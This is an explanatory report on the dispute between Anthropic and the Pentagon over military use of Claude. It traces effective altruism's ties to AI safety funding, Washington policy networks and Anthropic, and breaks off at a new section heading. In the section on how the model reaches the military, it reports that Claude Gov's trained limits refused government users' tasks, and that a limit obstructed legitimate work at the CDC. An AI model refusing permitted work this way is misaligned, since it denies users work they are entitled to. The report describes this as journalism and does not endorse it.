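# Effective Altruism, Anthropic and the Pentagon: The Dispute over Military Use of AI

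## What effective altruism is, and what the dispute is about

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns who decides what the American military may do with a commercial AI model. Anthropic develops Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on its own. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since that September) told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which software picks the target and fires without a person deciding. On 27 February 2026 President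 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Anthropic went to court. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the measures unlawful in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on a designation under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the judges had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably take the case. Going into December 2026,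 the Pentagon said it no longer used Claude.

During 2025, officials of the second Trump administration attacked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for its links to people who worry about AI catastrophe. The Pentagon kept buying from the company, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract talks became a public fight only in January and February 2026. On 27 February, Hegseth combined the two quarrels in a single post, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to seize a veto over military operations. Effective altruism is a movement in philanthropy and moral philosophy, known for buying malaria nets.

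Four men recur in the dispute. Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," as quoted in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memorandum behind the designation in the California case. He was still publicly defending the label in September 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency during the 2025 quarrel, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated for the company and has written at length about the dangers of AI, including surveillance and autonomous weapons.

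### Effective altruism and longtermism

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later gave the term its most careful definition. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and the use of those findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally, though MacAskill treats this as a working assumption that the movement could revise.

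The phrase "with a given unit of resources" leaves open how much anyone ought to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent wanted no duty of sacrifice in the definition, and 70 percent wanted no moral claims in it at all. On this account, effective altruism is a project that people with quite different moral views can join, and it has no doctrine about weapons, surveillance or the authority of the state. One member might reason from evidence that arming a democracy does a great deal of good, another might reason from evidence that it does harm, and both would be practicing effective altruism.

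A critic need not accept this definition. MacAskill says openly that he designed the concept with its public usefulness in mind, and that many critics and much of the public understand the term differently. A movement also consists of what its members fund and where they work, and Hegseth's charge makes more sense in light of that record than in light of the definition.

The effective altruism movement began with poverty. Its members look for problems that are large, that others neglect, and that money or effort can reduce. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, gives the example that governments in rich countries are typically willing to spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. At those figures, the same money saves roughly 180 times as many lives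 when spent on bednets. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks a child in a distant country counts as much as a child nearby. That principle, impartiality, also led part of the movement to campaign against factory farming, on the ground that animals' suffering counts too.

Longtermism extends impartiality across time. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes it as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is one of the chief moral tasks of the present. The argument has three premises: people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people alive today, there could be enormously many of them, and what we do now can predictably make their lives better or worse. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version. According to Thornley's *Summary*, they claim that the effect on the far future is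 what matters most about anything we do now.

The main difficulty is with the third premise. Few people have any record of predicting the effects of their actions over a century, let alone a millennium, and if nobody can, the size of the future gives no guidance about what to do now. Greaves and her co-editors treat prediction and control as a separate question in their volume, which includes both critics and supporters of longtermism. Effective altruists need not accept longtermism. Someone who gives only to malaria charities and has no opinion about the far future is as much a part of the movement as anyone.

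### How part of the movement came to fund AI safety

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could result if people lost control of them. Its main technical problem is alignment, or how to make a system's behavior match human intentions and values.

*Effective altruism in depth* makes the case for work on AI risk in the same steps as the case for bednets, but with much less certain numbers. AI as capable as people may arrive this century, perhaps within a decade, and could then speed up technological progress enormously. If that goes badly, a tiny elite could gain extreme power or humanity could lose control of the systems, and either outcome might last through every later generation. Yet only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful. The problem therefore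 looks huge and neglected. Longtermists will find it more pressing still, but anyone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe in the next few decades has reason enough to act for the sake of people already living.

The fear of concentrated power bears more directly on the Pentagon dispute than the fear of runaway machines does. In a January 2026 essay, which the government later put into the court record, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for hard limits on what democracies do with AI.

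The argument attracted money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving that draws on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The foundation first examined the subject in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief "shallow investigation" of the kind it uses to decide what to study further. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation's work, announced in a later post with the same main title that it would make the subject a major priority. He rated the cause extremely high in importance, high in neglectedness and reasonable in tractability, and described a larger "bet" on it than on any other focus area that year, though not necessarily in dollars.

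The sums were modest. The foundation gave $5.5 million that year to launch a center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Its total spending on AI risk was about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MacAskill reported in 2019 that the donors' foundation was giving away more than $200 million a year across all causes. But hardly anyone else was funding work on AI risk, so a small sum had a large effect, and MacAskill credits the movement with "significant impetus and support" in making technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

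### The movement, the field and the company

Hegseth's post conflated effective altruism, AI safety and Anthropic. The three do overlap, because people from the effective altruism movement helped start alignment teams at Anthropic and at its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the three are different kinds of thing, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

AI safety does not depend on effective altruism. An engineer who measures how often a model mistakes a bus for a tank is doing safety work, whatever they think about charity or the far future. The Pentagon does something similar when it evaluates a new model before using it.

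Anthropic is a business that sells Claude to companies and governments. The reasons it gave in the negotiations concerned its product and existing law, and a person with no interest in effective altruism could accept or reject them. According to the emails in the California record, Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". However, Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders created the company and contradict its "deeply held values". Hegseth therefore had some grounds for thinking that Anthropic was motivated by conviction as well as engineering concerns. The emails do not establish whether that conviction came from effective altruism.

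### How a commercial model reaches the military

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions of the model, called Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic trains the model and hands it over to the Pentagon or a contractor. Officials use it on platforms from companies such as Palantir, which builds data-analysis software, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing. Before a new version goes into service, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's.

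After that, the model stays as it is. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the installed model or switch it off, and the government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. Anthropic also cannot send out a patch, as a maker of ordinary software would. It has to train a replacement, which goes through testing again.

A developer can use training, monitoring or contracts to limit what customers do with a model. All three apply to the version of Claude sold to the public, but not all of them apply to Claude Gov.

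**Training** shapes what the model will agree to do. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as privacy, political freedom and the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Claude Gov keeps the dispositions its training gave it wherever it runs, so it can refuse a request on a classified network without anyone at Anthropic knowing. This is the technical basis of the government's case. The D.C. Circuit found that built-in restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing tasks requested by government users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was unimpressed by one episode the government relied on, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial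 model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about Claude Gov, but it does confirm that a trained limit can get in the way of legitimate official work.

**Monitoring** means software that tracks how people use the model. On commercial Claude, it can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block or alter anything.

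The dispute was over contract terms. An AI company's usage policy states what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platforms was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A company with a general objection to military work would probably not have agreed to that. The two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's version from the start, but they were only promises by the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the Pentagon kept them. On the day of the ban, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that it was hard to see how Anthropic would monitor whether anyone was using its software for mass surveillance.

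Anthropic and the Pentagon fought hard over terms that Anthropic could not enforce and that the Pentagon said it had no plans to break. The government argues that a military cannot plan around a supplier's reading of a contract, that elected leaders answer for military operations, and that the law already limits what those leaders may do. The D.C. Circuit pointed to a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered an overseas operation already under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customers how the model fails, and that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it found the terms unacceptable, and neither side disputes that the Pentagon was free to do so. The lawsuits are about whether the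 Pentagon could also label the company a security risk, and whether the president could shut it out of the rest of the government.

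## Effective altruism in Washington, 2022 to 2024

When Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism in February 2026, some people in Silicon Valley and Congress had been using the phrase as an insult for about three years. It became an insult because of a fraud, a news investigation, a boardroom fight and a California bill, all of which had some connection to Anthropic.

### The collapse of FTX

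FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor. He had gone into finance to "earn to give", or make a lot of money and donate it, an idea he had heard from MacAskill as a student. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI and pandemics among its main causes. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

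Critics asked whether the philosophy had contributed to the crime. Earlier in 2022 Bankman-Fried had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would, with some caveats, take a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. The critics said that a man who reasons that way will gamble with other people's savings. MacAskill replied that he and others had long warned against doing harm for the sake of a good cause. Nothing in the definition of effective altruism justifies theft, but the movement had celebrated Bankman-Fried and planned around his money when his appetite for risk was already known.

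He had also spent about $40 million on the 2022 elections, most of it on Democrats. More than $10 million went to support Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher who lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. Republicans therefore had some reason to see the movement's money as partisan before there was much debate about AI in Washington.

### The policy fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had in effect created in 2022.

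Horizon looks for people who understand AI or biotechnology, gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, and introduces them to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office suit each other, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government.

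Some fellows worked in offices with influence over AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

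The fellowships were a small part of what the foundation spent in Washington. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and it gave the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the government, more than $15 million in spring 2023. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running RAND by then.

Most of the critics in Politico's reporting were concerned with AI's present harms. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest.

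Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He rejected the suggestion of a financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned down donors who wanted specific policy outcomes.

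### Was the network hidden?

Within days, Lazzaro (2023) made a stronger claim in Fortune, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The word "covertly" is the weakest part of the charge, because Open Philanthropy has a public page for the first group of fellows that gives the amount of the grant ($2,869,940, awarded in January 2022) and the names and hosts of all 15 fellows. Two of them worked in Congress, three in federal agencies and ten in think tanks and other nonprofits. Politico took many of its facts from the biographies on Horizon's website.

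The disclosure had gaps, though. In a document last updated in August 2022, the foundation had told applicants that it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity, but this wording is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody screened for such views. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from the foundation, but it would have been a lot. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another of the couple's charities, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show nearly $11 million more in 2024 from two sponsors of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose original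 donors can stay anonymous.

The best evidence of concealment concerns RAND. In April 2023 RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the draft was not final. That may well be true, but lawmakers had good reason to want to know who was circulating such a plan and who was paying for related research at RAND.

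Outside money for congressional staff was also normal. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had just placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the program's money, and a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the program. Horizon contributed $150,000 to it, and two of the six fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The association placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers across the government that year, and TechCongress, a separate nonprofit, had placed nearly 100 people since 2016. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and paid too little to replace the expertise.

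By that standard, Horizon was unusual mainly in how much of its early money came from one donor with a strong view of the subject. The companies backing the science association's program had a more direct commercial stake in AI law than a foundation did. Horizon's fellows worked in both parties' offices. The Washington Examiner later counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also took fellows.

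Moskovitz did have a conflict of interest, because he had personally invested in Anthropic while his foundation paid people who might help write the rules for it. He promised that any returns would go back into philanthropy. That makes a profit motive less likely, but a donor can also distort policy out of sincere conviction. On licensing, the central proposal, Anthropic did not take the position that the theory predicts. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had said publicly in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners".

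The network's effect on policy is harder to establish. Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow altered a particular bill, and Congress did not enact Blumenthal's licensing plan. People with ties to CSET had more visible success in the Biden White House. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from the center, and Buchanan became a leading architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later defended. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The article concedes that donors often fund people who already agree with them, so Buchanan's funding is poor evidence about why he held his views. It does help explain why people with those views were so well placed when the government looked for experts.

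### The accelerationists and the OpenAI board

Three days after Politico's report, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths the technology could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. He described a long campaign against technology and listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among its names. His "patron saints" included two pseudonymous writers from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name parodies effective altruism.

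Accelerationists hold that markets and rapid technological growth are the surest way to improve human life, and that people who want to control AI will concentrate power in a few companies and the state. Their disagreement with effective altruists is partly about facts. Andreessen also wanted to save as many lives as possible, but he thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was close to zero and the harm from delay would be very large. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at even a few percent will reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning. The two sides also disagree about government power, and an accelerationist could win that separate argument even if the danger were real, by showing that regulators would make matters worse.

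On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's organizations. The directors then asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and suggested merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined both proposals. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had returned and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

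Many people in the industry concluded that a sect had nearly destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion, though the evidence for this is thin. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. But the other two votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive with no known tie to the movement. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the affair, found in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust led to the firing, that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the launch of ChatGPT. She and the law firm differed on whether the board was right, but neither described a plot to stop AI.

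Still, the episode did more to make the movement look dangerous to investors than FTX, where Bankman-Fried had lost other people's money. Toner and McCauley had used a legal power over one of the world's most valuable startups and would not fully explain why at the time.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then on the market was known to have used. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down models still under their control, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

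One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. Opponents could therefore present the bill as the work of the same network, but they also had better arguments. Andreessen's firm and Meta objected that a developer who releases a model openly cannot control what others do with it, and that the fear of lawsuits would discourage such releases. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules so that companies would not face a different law in each state. Supporters answered that the bill would require large companies to do roughly what they had already promised. These supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, neither of which was plausibly a front for effective altruism.

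Anthropic did not support the original bill. In July it asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that the company was not certain of this. Many AI safety advocates had preferred the stronger version, which suggests that Anthropic was not taking orders from their movement. But it ended up friendlier to the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

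In 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, the accusation reappeared in Congress in a new form. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding records of RAND's work on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts for the order, while RAND had described its part as initial recommendations. Cruz had good reason to ask about this, but he also linked RAND, Open Philanthropy, Horizon, Anthropic and OpenAI to an alleged Democratic plan to censor Americans, and dismissed the government's planned safety standards as "woke".

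Cruz got some details wrong in his letter. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and he described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had given up in December 2023. Raji had earlier criticized the network for ignoring misinformation and bias, whereas Cruz accused it of using them as a pretext. By the end of 2024, critics on both left and right could use "effective altruism" to mean a rich and secretive lobby for AI regulation. In 2025 David Sacks made the same accusation from inside the White House.

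### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Anthropic's first funding came largely from people who worried about AI catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to research on AI risk, led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Neither man's share of the round is public, but the Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz's stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

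Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, in April 2022. FTX and its affiliates supplied about $500 million of the $580 million, making them by far the largest early backers. Amodei has since said that the company gave Bankman-Fried nonvoting shares and kept him off the board. After FTX went bankrupt, its managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. By then Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and the effective altruist donors who had funded Anthropic's start were no longer its main source of money.

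Anthropic's personal ties to effective altruism go back further. Amodei was among the first 50 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. He once shared a house with Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, and he advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Fortune (2025) reported that his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on safety. Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, was formerly married to MacAskill. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that all of the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. The pledge fits effective altruism well, but many billionaires outside the movement have also promised to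 give away most of their fortunes.

People tied to effective altruism have held positions in Anthropic's governance, which could give the movement control over the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023 and left the board the following year. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. In early 2025 the trust's three members were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. All three had ties to the movement, which Anthropic says is not important to it. The trust is weaker than its membership suggests, however. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the company's filing for its stock market listing and concluded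 that the founders would run Anthropic indefinitely and could overrule the trust with the employees' help. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance and had little to do with AI safety.

### The company's denials

Amodei has said publicly that he is not an effective altruist, though he shares some of the movement's ideas, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile. This is believable because effective altruism has no membership test, and someone can sign a giving pledge and live with one of the movement's leaders without considering himself part of it.

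His sister went further, telling Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". She is entitled to choose her own label, but her answer is misleading about how distant she was from the movement, because her husband had helped build two of its most important institutions. Some effective altruists were annoyed by the answer and thought she would have done better to acknowledge the connection and explain where she disagreed.

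Askell told the same magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". This is consistent with the record if she meant that Anthropic has no formal affiliation with the movement and does not choose its products by calculating how to do the most good. Anthropic takes most of its money from ordinary investors and customers, and it had asked for a weaker SB 1047. But she was wrong if she meant that the movement had little to do with how the company came about. Its founders, first investors and trustees came in large part from the same small circle, and many of them had worried about AI together for years before the company was founded.

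## The Trump administration and Anthropic in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to report when they were training very large models and to share their safety test results. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a huge company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. David Sacks spent much of the year arguing that the rules Anthropic wanted would benefit Anthropic rather than the public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon and other agencies were approving Claude for sensitive work and buying it.

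### The new AI policy

Trump's officials objected more to rules for AI companies than to testing. Biden had set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the center kept testing models, with the companies' agreement, for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

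State laws were a bigger obstacle. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported 600 bills to regulate AI the year before, of which 100 became law. In May the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The White House argued that fifty sets of rules would confuse companies and slow them in the race with China. OpenAI and Google pushed for the provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and Anthropic lobbied against it.

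On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. Still, the White House had lost to members of its own party. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, led the effort to remove the provision.

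On 23 July Trump released an AI Action Plan and signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He told agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and politically neutral, with possible exceptions for national security systems. The order does not restrict what companies sell to other customers. Anthropic praised the plan's proposals on energy, federal use of AI and safety testing, and asked for strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about their work.

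### What officials held against Anthropic

Albergotti's May report, which relies on anonymous sources, is an early account of the White House's anger at Anthropic. According to one source, officials at a White House meeting complained about the company's lobbying and its links to three people who had worked for Biden: Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute; Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; and Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI and was advising Anthropic. Officials were also annoyed that Amodei had predicted AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

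Anthropic employed Republicans too, including a lobbyist and a legislative analyst. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that in June it was close to hiring another as its chief lobbyist after months of searching. But the officials had a substantive complaint about Buchanan. He had helped write Biden's limits on selling advanced chips abroad, and he was working against a policy Trump had just negotiated in person, which let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of them. The administration thought that refusing the Gulf states would push them toward China.

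The day after Albergotti's report, Sacks combined these complaints into a theory on the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He described a network centered on effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic. According to Sacks, Open Philanthropy paid groups to spread fear of AI, Biden's staff turned that fear into policy, and some of the staff then went to work for Anthropic. He said the goal was "global compute governance", or national and international control of the chips and data centers that AI needs.

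The personal links were real, and one was closer than Sacks realized. He described Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, as the man handing out Open Philanthropy's money, but Karnofsky had already moved to Anthropic. However, such links can't show whether Anthropic's staff were following a plan or had taken jobs with people who agreed with them. Sacks also said that the network's members had only recently rebranded themselves as China hawks to appeal to Republicans. But Biden's officials had already shown their concern about China by imposing sweeping limits on chip sales to it in October 2022, more than two years before Trump returned to office. They may well have wanted to slow the spread of AI too.

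Sacks's better argument didn't depend on anyone's motives. He accepted that AI might one day escape human control, but he thought China was more likely to win the AI race, with a chance of perhaps 30 percent. China would ignore American rules, so rules that held back American companies might prevent a loss of control but make a Chinese win even more likely. To answer him, critics have to show either that loss of control is more likely than he thinks or that the rules would hold American companies back very little.

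Sacks also said that the greatest danger of AI was "the risk that government uses it to control all of us". That is close to Anthropic's reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks was thinking mainly of left-wing officials deciding what chatbots may say, while Amodei worried about any government using AI for mass surveillance. Still, both feared state power, which the administration left out when it later described Anthropic as a "radical left" company.

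In November Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors to work on AI's existential risks. Open Philanthropy had given by far the most. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognized.

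The poll doesn't show that the donors caused the difference, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize a technology the state is promoting. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. His argument works well for the donors but less well for Anthropic, because Amodei had done a lot to publicize the fear of lost jobs.

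### The quarrel over law enforcement

By September, officials were also complaining about what Anthropic would let them do with Claude. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down federal law enforcement contractors who wanted to use Claude for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use the model. The report relies on two anonymous senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment.

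The officials said Anthropic's terms were vague and suspected it of enforcing them according to its politics. One thought the company was passing moral judgment on how the police do their jobs. Contractors could not always switch suppliers, because in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

The complaint about vagueness was fair. Federal agents watch people as part of their work, often with a court's permission, and Anthropic had not defined what "domestic surveillance" meant for them. OpenAI's policy banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which allowed for lawful investigations. The suspicion of political bias had less support. The ban had been in place for a long time, and the officials gave no example of Anthropic refusing Trump's agencies something it had allowed Biden's.

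Albergotti compared Claude to Microsoft Office, whose maker doesn't ask whether an agency is using Excel to count weapons or pencils. The comparison explains why officials found the restrictions so strange. But Claude can read a million people's messages and pick out the suspicious ones, which Excel can't do, so Anthropic has more reason to care how its product is used. That same autumn the Pentagon, a much larger customer, began asking for "all lawful uses" of Claude, which again raised the question of whether a supplier should restrict how the government uses its product.

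### The charge of regulatory capture

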